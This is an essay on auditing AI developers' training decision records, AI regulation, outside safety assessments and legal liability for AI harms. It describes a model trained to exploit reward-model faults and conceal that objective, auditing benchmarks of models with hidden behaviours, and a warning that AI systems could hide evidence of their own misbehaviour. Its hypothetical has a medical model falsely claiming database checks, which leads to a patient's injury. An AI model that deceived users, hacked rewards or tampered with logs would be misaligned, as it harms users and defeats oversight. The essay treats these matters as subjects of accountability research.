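Suppose an auditor arrives in June and picks DR-118, the hypothetical record of Ines Duarte's change to the prompt for rewriting medical answers. The auditor works forward from the record, checking that version 6 of the prompt is in the code history, that the generator used it from February 9, and that its conversations are in the manifest. Duarte predicted that the trained model would bury the warning in under 2% of answers to 500 test questions. Her record still passes if the real figure was 5%, because an honest prediction can be wrong, but it fails if nobody tested the model on those questions.

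The auditor might work back from a reply in which the released model approves a double dose. The developer has to produce the medical conversations in the manifest, the prompt and generator version behind each one, and the entries recording their approval. It doesn't have to prove what caused the reply, which would take experiments. The trail may also lead to another company if the developer bought access to that company's generator. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want developers to log such handoffs as events, with the exact version of the outside model and how they obtained it, so that an auditor knows where to ask next.

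Comparing an entry with the logs proves little if the same AI agent wrote both. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. An auditor should ask which people and AI agents can write to the logs.

In an interview, the auditor can ask about things the entry leaves out, though people will speak less freely with a manager in the room. Tomasz Wrona, the pharmacist who objected to Duarte's prompt, might say that his objection was much stronger than her summary of it. It would be normal for Duarte to forget by June whether the trial left 4 buried warnings or 6, but if she can't say why showing the rewriting model the whole constitution was a bad idea, she may have signed a record that someone or something else wrote.

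Missing entries are the hardest problem. The auditor can start by using the code history to list every change between two releases. Suppose company rules required a full record for 60 of those changes and 57 have one. The other three break the rules, and the auditor would want to know who made them. But an omission, like the lack of tool-use examples in Claude's safety training, doesn't appear in the code.

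To find omissions that someone discussed, the auditor needs another source, such as meeting notes. Ecologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same arithmetic works here. Suppose the decision records contain 80 decisions, the meeting notes mention 50, and 40 are in both. The records then seem to capture 40 out of 50, or 80%, of all decisions, so the total is about

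(80 × 50) / 40 = 100

The two sources together contain 90 different decisions, which leaves about 10 in neither. This estimate assumes the sources are independent, but it is probably too low because important decisions are more likely than minor ones to appear in both.

### What the law already requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring reasons. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made," what the developer designed the model to optimize for, and the origin and filtering of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission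 gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The final version of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply, came out in July 2025. As in the 2024 draft, developers who follow it document the models and methods behind any synthetic data. Its documentation form also has a field for how and why the developer made its key design decisions, but the recommended length is 200 words, which is shorter than Duarte's record for one prompt.

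The public gets less information. Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and the Commission's template for it has a section where they state whether they generated synthetic data, of what type, and with which models. The template doesn't require the prompts, the filters or the names of the people who approved them.

Two California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Under AB 2013, developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data generation. Explaining why they needed it is optional. SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a safety framework, along with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models and of how much outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.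 SB 53 handles secrecy sensibly. A company may redact these publications to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Types of training data, use of synthetic data, and the main models that generated it | The public |
| Safety frameworks and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public, with redactions |
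| Key design choices and their rationale, and methods for generating and filtering data | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Individual prompts and cutoffs, rejected options, dissent, and who approved what | Nobody, as a matter of routine |

The last row contains most of a decision record. A regulator might obtain some of it by demanding more detail about design choices, but only if the developer wrote it down.

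Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, find it unclear whether this covers synthetic data used only for training. Marking such data could also do harm, because a model might learn to treat the mark as a meaningful feature. They suggest keeping two versions of a dataset and stripping the machine-readable marks from one before training. An auditor who examined the stripped version would have to rely on the manifest to know which items were synthetic.

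### Evidence that access helps

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, an auditing game. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers in reinforcement learning, even when this meant exploiting their faults. Much of the training used synthetic documents about 52 invented faults, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal its objective.

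Four teams who knew nothing about the model's hidden objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data and studying the model's internal activity. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective.

This result is encouraging, but the game used one model and only one team went without access, so that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The game also tested access to data and models, not to records of who had chosen what. A better test of the proposal would give every team the weights and data, and give half of them decision records containing a few false entries.

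A successor, *AuditBench* (2026), has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secretly opposing AI regulation. An AI agent audits them. It did best with tools for asking the model varied questions, though some tools for examining the model's internals also helped. Access to more material is evidently not enough if the auditor can't use it well. Models that learned their hidden behavior from synthetic documents were easier to catch than models trained on demonstrations of it.

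Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, makes a different argument for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. Both points are reasonable and favor auditing decisions as training proceeds. But Apollo reports no experiment, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

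### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No developer appears to have published an outside audit of its decision records. The nearest comparison is METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI has accelerated research at Anthropic.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

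METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see part of the basis for this estimate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

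Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. This is plausible, since an explanation of what speeds up research would partly show competitors how to do the same. But the redactions still seriously limit outside review, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can read METR's interpretation but can't form their own. METR even found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

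METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

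The public sentence may well have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor of decision records should likewise compare the reasons a company publishes for a decision with the ones its staff wrote down at the time.

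Outside reviewers sometimes reject a company's argument. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a staff survey that METR considered nearly uninformative about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. The report also relied heavily on evidence that was not public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. By contrast, Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could comment on the redactions. Auditors of decision records should insist on seeing both versions.

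### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

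OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. These reviews would be a good time to check decision records, because the company could hold a model back while an entry was missing.

A safety case doesn't replace those records. Suppose the medication developer claims in its safety case that its model gives safe advice about missed doses, and cites a test of 500 questions. The claim could be true for those questions, and the records could still show that the pharmacist asked for harder ones and someone turned him down. An auditor who has only the safety case sees just the evidence that the company chose to present, but one who also has the records can trace each claim to the decisions it depends on.

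Outsiders are about to see some of this material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

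Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, unpaid, assessing how well the company's internal tests detect faults such as deception. They will see selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing, safety-case documents, and the unedited reasoning of a few models. They can request more, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish both the requests and the refusals. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

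METR's own terms have varied too. In September, METR (2026) summarized an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a lighter review for METR, published as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What the developer could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
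| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, which removed most of the key evidence |
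| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Request redactions, and bar results on internal-only models |

Most of these terms would let an auditor check entries that the developer had supplied. To look for missing entries, the auditor would also need the full code history and some source the developer didn't select. Anthropic may now be offering something closer to that kind of access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are to have employee-level access for safety reviews.

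### Confidentiality and verification

Developers have good reasons for keeping decision records private. A competitor could copy the prompts and rewards, and someone trying to get around a model's safety training could learn what its filters miss. Staff may write more candidly if strangers won't read their names and mistakes. Giving copies to outsiders also creates more places from which the records could be stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

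Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, makes the best argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. If a few evaluators judge such evidence in private, the field can't develop standards for judging it.

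This objection is serious for a private verdict that a model is safe, but it matters less for whether the records are genuine. Two competent auditors should agree on whether someone wrote an entry before the training run began, whatever they think about AI risk. A developer could therefore let auditors check the records in confidence, as long as it published as much as possible of the evidence for its safety claims.

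METR has tried a compromise between the two. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it wrote a private report for each company that took part. The companies then approved what it could disclose, and METR wrote one report for the public. An auditor of decision records could similarly publish a signed summary, such as:

"We matched 60 changes to the company's decision records and found no entry for three. The company refused our request for its March meeting notes. Redactions did not change our conclusions."

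The auditor could add the latest hash from the company's log, to expose any later changes. But readers can easily assume that a signature covers more than the auditor checked. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem with synthetic data. Some vendors cite security certificates as evidence that nobody can infer private facts from the data they generate, although those certificates cover how a company handles data. An auditor's summary should therefore list the tests the auditor ran and the material they never saw.

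Controlled access helps prevent theft and copying. Auditors can read the records on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will, and leave with only their notes. This doesn't make them much more independent, because the company still decides who comes in and what they see. As partial remedies, Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's findings unredacted. The committee has more standing to question OpenAI's managers than a visiting researcher, but it still belongs to the organization under assessment. A public body with legal powers would be more independent. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

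*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give a company time to fix what they find before they publish it. This is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but when a decision record is missing, the company's quickest fix is to write one after the fact. The auditor should copy the log before telling the company about the gap, so that nobody can pass off an entry written in June as one from March.

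## Assigning responsibility from the record

Even a complete record and a proven cause don't settle who is responsible for a harm. Suppose the company behind the medication model asks an AI agent for ways to make users happier. The agent proposes a reward for answers that users rate as reassuring, and attaches a summary of a successful trial. A manager approves the proposal twenty minutes later. A reviewer reads a random sample of 200 of the 40,000 answers written by the newly trained model and finds nothing wrong. After release, the model sometimes tells users that it has checked their prescriptions in a drug-interaction database, though it has no access to one. A user believes it, combines two medicines and ends up in the hospital. The company retrains the model several times without the reward, and the false claims stop.

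The retraining shows what caused the deception, but not who deserves blame, whose job it was to prevent the harm, or who owes the patient money. People use the word "responsible" for all of these. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes a sea captain who gets drunk and loses his ship. The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because of his position, for the loss because he caused it, and in law because he was negligent.

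| Responsibility | What it asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made the harm happen? | The reward signal, and everyone whose actions put it into the model, including the agent |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | The manager, if they could have seen the danger and had a fair chance to avoid it; the reviewer much less |
| Organizational | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The owner of the reward, and whoever decided how much checking it needed |
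| Legal | Who must pay or face a penalty? | Usually the company, sometimes even if nobody was careless |

The agent has only the first kind of responsibility, because it can't pay damages, the company had given it no authority to approve anything, and few people would think it deserves blame.

A decision record helps most with the organizational question, provided the company assigned responsibility before anything went wrong. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, developers that follow the code must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, without which an owner may be unable to manage the risk.

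### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing, and blaming the whole group, because that treats the people who could have prevented the harm like those who couldn't.

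The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum described three further obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. A company that calls the invented database checks "a quirk the model picked up" is both treating a bug as inevitable and blaming the computer.

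Decision records reduce this problem because they contain the information needed to apply Thompson's test. They could show that the manager saw only the agent's summary, and that the reviewer had no part in choosing the reward. But they could also make the problem worse. If the company responds to the accident by requiring eight signatures for every new reward, each signer may assume that the other seven looked closely. The record would then look more careful, but each signer would bear less of the blame. It would be better to have one owner and require everyone else to state what they checked.

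### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to divide the blame among them. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes there may be nobody to blame at all. In his view, we hold people responsible for a machine when they know how it will behave and can control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible for its design, but an operator who ignores the manual takes over that responsibility. A machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Its makers and operators then have too little control over it to be blamed fairly.

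Daniel Tigard disputes this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that blame is only one way we hold people responsible. We can also ask them to explain their judgment or put things right, even when they did not foresee the result. Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped develop the tracking and tracing conditions, and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but divide it into four parts. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which means knowing one's duties in advance and being able to carry them out.

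Records help most with the last three. Anyone entitled to an explanation can get one from them, and people can learn from them beforehand what they are answerable for. Records can't make someone culpable for an unforeseeable result.

Most results, though, are foreseeable at some level of detail. Nobody at the company could have guessed that the model would invent a database, just as nobody at OpenAI chose to reward goblins. But it was easy to predict that a model rewarded for reassuring people would overstate its case, especially after OpenAI had described how user ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Matthias's argument therefore defends the manager much better against the charge of causing this particular lie than against the charge of approving a risky reward in twenty minutes.

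A developer could misuse its records by filling them with statements of ignorance. An entry such as "effects on honesty unknown" may be true and still serve mainly as an excuse. An auditor who sees one should ask who released the model without finding out what those effects were.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, described nearly the reverse error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve the signal to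 close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame.

In the example, the reviewer is the obvious candidate. Theirs is the last human name before the release, and they read the answers and found nothing. But if 0.5% of the answers contained the false claim, the chance that a random sample of 200 had none of them was

(1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Even if the sample did contain one, the reviewer couldn't have told an invented database check from a real one, because they saw only text and had no log of the tools the model had used.

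Decision records could do real damage by giving a company under pressure someone convenient to blame, such as a junior employee whose name appears beside "reviewed and approved". The remedy is to record the limits of each person's control. If the entry records that the reviewer asked for the tool logs, that the manager said there was no time, and that the reviewer had no power to stop the release, it protects the reviewer and is evidence that responsibility lies with the manager, and may also lie with whoever above the manager set the schedule.

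Of these problems, records are most likely to reduce that of many hands. They partly narrow the responsibility gap by showing whether something was unknown because nobody could have known it or because nobody tried to find out. They can reduce the moral crumple zone or make it worse, depending almost entirely on how the company writes them.

### What a record proves about negligence

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. A decision record is mainly evidence about whether the company took reasonable care, because it can show what the company could foresee, what else it could have done, and how it chose.

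Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. If a colleague had warned that the reward would favor false comfort, that warning would be very damaging to the company. The lack of a warning wouldn't clear the company, because the test is what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

Rejected options help to show that a safer course was available. A judge can compare its cost with the risk, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

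B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing the new reward for false claims would have cost $30,000, and that a memo puts the chance of a serious injury at 1% and its cost at $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000, assuming the test would have caught the fault, so the company should have run it. Courts rarely have such neat numbers and don't have to use the formula. A record with an estimate of the risk and the price of a rejected test would supply both sides of it.

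Good records can also help the defendant. A company that tested the reward sensibly, answered the objections and kept the results may persuade a court that it took reasonable care, even though someone was hurt. The patient seldom needs to choose between the manager and the reviewer, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work.

### Liability without fault in Europe

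Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay even if nobody was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the American version to the California judge Roger Traynor, who wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries instead of people "who are powerless to protect themselves." Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for consumer software in 1996, and Europe is about to adopt it.

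The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter service there after December 8, 2026 (corrected from December 9 in the original text). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Neither the manager's good intentions nor the reviewer's diligence is a defense.

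The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Losing money is not in itself one of these harms, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out in an article about companies that sell AI agents, so the directive doesn't cover every kind of deception. The patient who went to the hospital could claim under it, but a user whom the model persuaded to buy an unnecessary subscription would need to rely on contract or consumer law.

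The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two. They don't have to prove which training decision produced the defect, so they could win without ever seeing a decision record. But records matter to how the case would unfold:

1. **Plausibility.** The patient presents the conversation and the hospital's report. If these make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal.
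2. **Disclosure.** The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a dump of a million log entries might not do.
3. **Presumptions.** If the company fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once there is a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.
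4. **Rebuttal.** The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions, and its own records may be the best evidence it has.

A company can also escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An entry showing that its staff didn't know about the defect wouldn't be enough, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it. The defense would probably fail if an entry showed that a staff member had predicted the problem.

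Several companies may be liable to the patient for the same damage, and each can be liable for the whole amount. A business that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. The company that pays can seek compensation from the others, and records of who supplied or changed what could then be very useful. It isn't clear whether training data bought from another developer would count as a component of the finished model.

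With under four months left to implement the directive, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which the government published on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill on December 4.

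National laws will also differ in ways that affect records. Finland will continue to exclude the defense based on the state of knowledge, while Germany allows it for most products. Finnish and Swedish drafts may make the presumption for complex cases easier to trigger, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this. By contrast, the BDI, German industry's main federation, has called for a narrow reading of the new rules and stronger protection of trade secrets, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026).

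The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the law to cover testing and development as well. That would fill a gap, because the product directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service, and an agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The center-right replied that the AI Act is enough. Momha prefers targeted amendments to existing law, with synthetic data as its own regulatory category.

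### The American cases

American courts have not yet decided how far product liability applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claim of defective design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as rejecting the blanket argument that product law can't apply to software. The case settled before the court ruled on the merits. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, courts have adopted no general theory of what duty an AI company owes or what makes a chatbot defective, and causation remains central.

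Most of the attention has moved to California, where Judge Stephen Murphy signed a Superior Court order on February 3 bringing together lawsuits against OpenAI from around the state (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). There are twelve, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing its sycophantic design. In one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against the company in October.

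Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in three Florida cases about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, "much less a defective one." Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Whether a chatbot is a product is a question of law, so no decision record can settle it. Records would matter much more to the allegation of rushed testing, because a plaintiff would want to see who shortened the tests, who objected, and what they expected to happen.

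### A constitution as the standard

If a developer's published constitution promises honesty and the model invents database checks, it is tempting to treat the difference as the developer's fault.

In *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* (Frazier, 2026), legal scholar Kevin Frazier sees difficulties with comparing Claude's constitution to a real one. He observes that Anthropic wrote it without the consent of the people its model affects, and that only code and training enforce it. No court interprets it, and users have no formal part in changing it.

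A court could still use such a document as evidence. European judges must consider how a company presents its product when they decide how much safety people may expect, and a public promise of honesty is arguably part of that presentation. Consumer protection law, which prohibits misleading claims, might also apply. In negligence cases, American courts often let a jury consider evidence that a company broke its own rules, but they generally don't treat those rules as the legal standard of care. If they did, a company could reduce its liability by promising less.

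That last danger is a good reason not to make the constitution the standard. Many of its provisions are also ideals that no current training method can guarantee, and some conflict. It would be fairer to hold the developer to the process the constitution implies. If the company told the public, in the version in force at the time, that honesty matters, a court or auditor can ask whether anyone tested the new reward for dishonesty. The manager's twenty-minute approval falls short of that process, whatever one thinks of the constitution's wording.

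### Records that discourage candor

If courts can demand decision records, staff may stop writing anything useful in them. Chappidi and colleagues found some resistance to record-keeping even when no lawsuit was expected. In court, a frank written objection can become the plaintiff's strongest evidence, so a company may prefer to discuss objections without writing them down.

Some evidence suggests that the fear is reasonable. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors different versions of a case against a carmaker. They tended to punish the company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Yet Hand's formula requires much the same comparison. A company may therefore be punished more heavily for keeping a record of the analysis that the law calls for.

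The objection is weaker where liability doesn't depend on fault. Under the European directive, the patient can win without showing what the manager knew, so keeping no record protects the company much less. It also leaves the company without the evidence it would need to rebut a presumption. Keeping no record is more attractive in a negligence case, where the patient has to prove carelessness. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers, so involving lawyers won't always keep a record secret.

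Several remedies are available, and they work on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory retention | Stops a company from deleting records before a claim arrives | Doesn't make anyone write candidly |
| Adverse inferences | Lets a court assume the worst when records are missing | May not reach records that nobody had a duty to write |
| Protected reporting | Lets staff report mistakes with less fear of punishment | A company could use it to hide ordinary evidence |
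| Organizational responsibility | Puts the cost on the company instead of its junior staff | Gives individuals less reason to be careful |

A retention rule should last at least ten years, because that is the directive's ordinary limit for claims after a product reaches the market.

An adverse inference from missing records depends on a duty to keep them. In American federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. The European presumption applies when a defendant withholds evidence at its disposal, so it may not cover a company that never made the record. Legislators could close this gap by making decision records a mandatory safety requirement. Under the directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent the harm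 in question, but they would have to accept that a duty to keep records is such a requirement.

Aviation offers the best model for protected reporting. Pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. American law also keeps the official accident board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays.

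For AI, the protection should cover reports of problems and analyses written after an accident, but not the original decision record. A reviewer who notices that the review tool hides the model's tool use could then report this to an independent body without risking their job. The manager's approval of the reward would remain available to the patient's lawyers. If the protection covered both, a company could shield any awkward decision by filing it as an incident report.

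These remedies work better together. Retention and adverse inferences discourage the company from staying silent, while protected reporting and organizational responsibility make it safer for its staff to be candid. A system that relied on goodwill alone would probably fail, because a developer, unlike an artist who wants credit, has reason to understate its part in a harm.

### Whether to name individuals

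There is a good case for putting names in the record. An investigator who wants to know why a decision was made needs to know which person to interview, not just which department was responsible. People may also take more care over a decision that carries their name. Leaving names out doesn't reliably protect junior staff. A company looking for someone to blame can identify the reviewer from a shift schedule, and the reviewer would then have no record showing that their role was limited.

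The main argument against naming individuals is that other people may misuse the names. Strangers may harass an employee over a model's behavior, managers may punish honest objections, and plaintiffs may sue individuals to pressure the company. Naming an owner can also give a false impression of human control if agents did most of the work and the owner barely understood it.

Plaintiffs and regulators can pursue senior executives as well as junior staff. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside its companies, on claims that include defective design and failure to warn. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalize one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.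 This rule focuses on people with the authority to provide more time or staff.

The best arrangement is probably to name everyone in the confidential record, state how much each person could see and change, and publish only the names of senior staff. The company would pay for injuries and discipline staff for deceit or recklessness, but not for honest mistakes. In the example, the patient would recover damages from the company. The manager would have to explain the twenty minutes, and an executive would have to explain why the process allowed them. The reviewer, who wrote down that the tool logs were missing, should keep their job.
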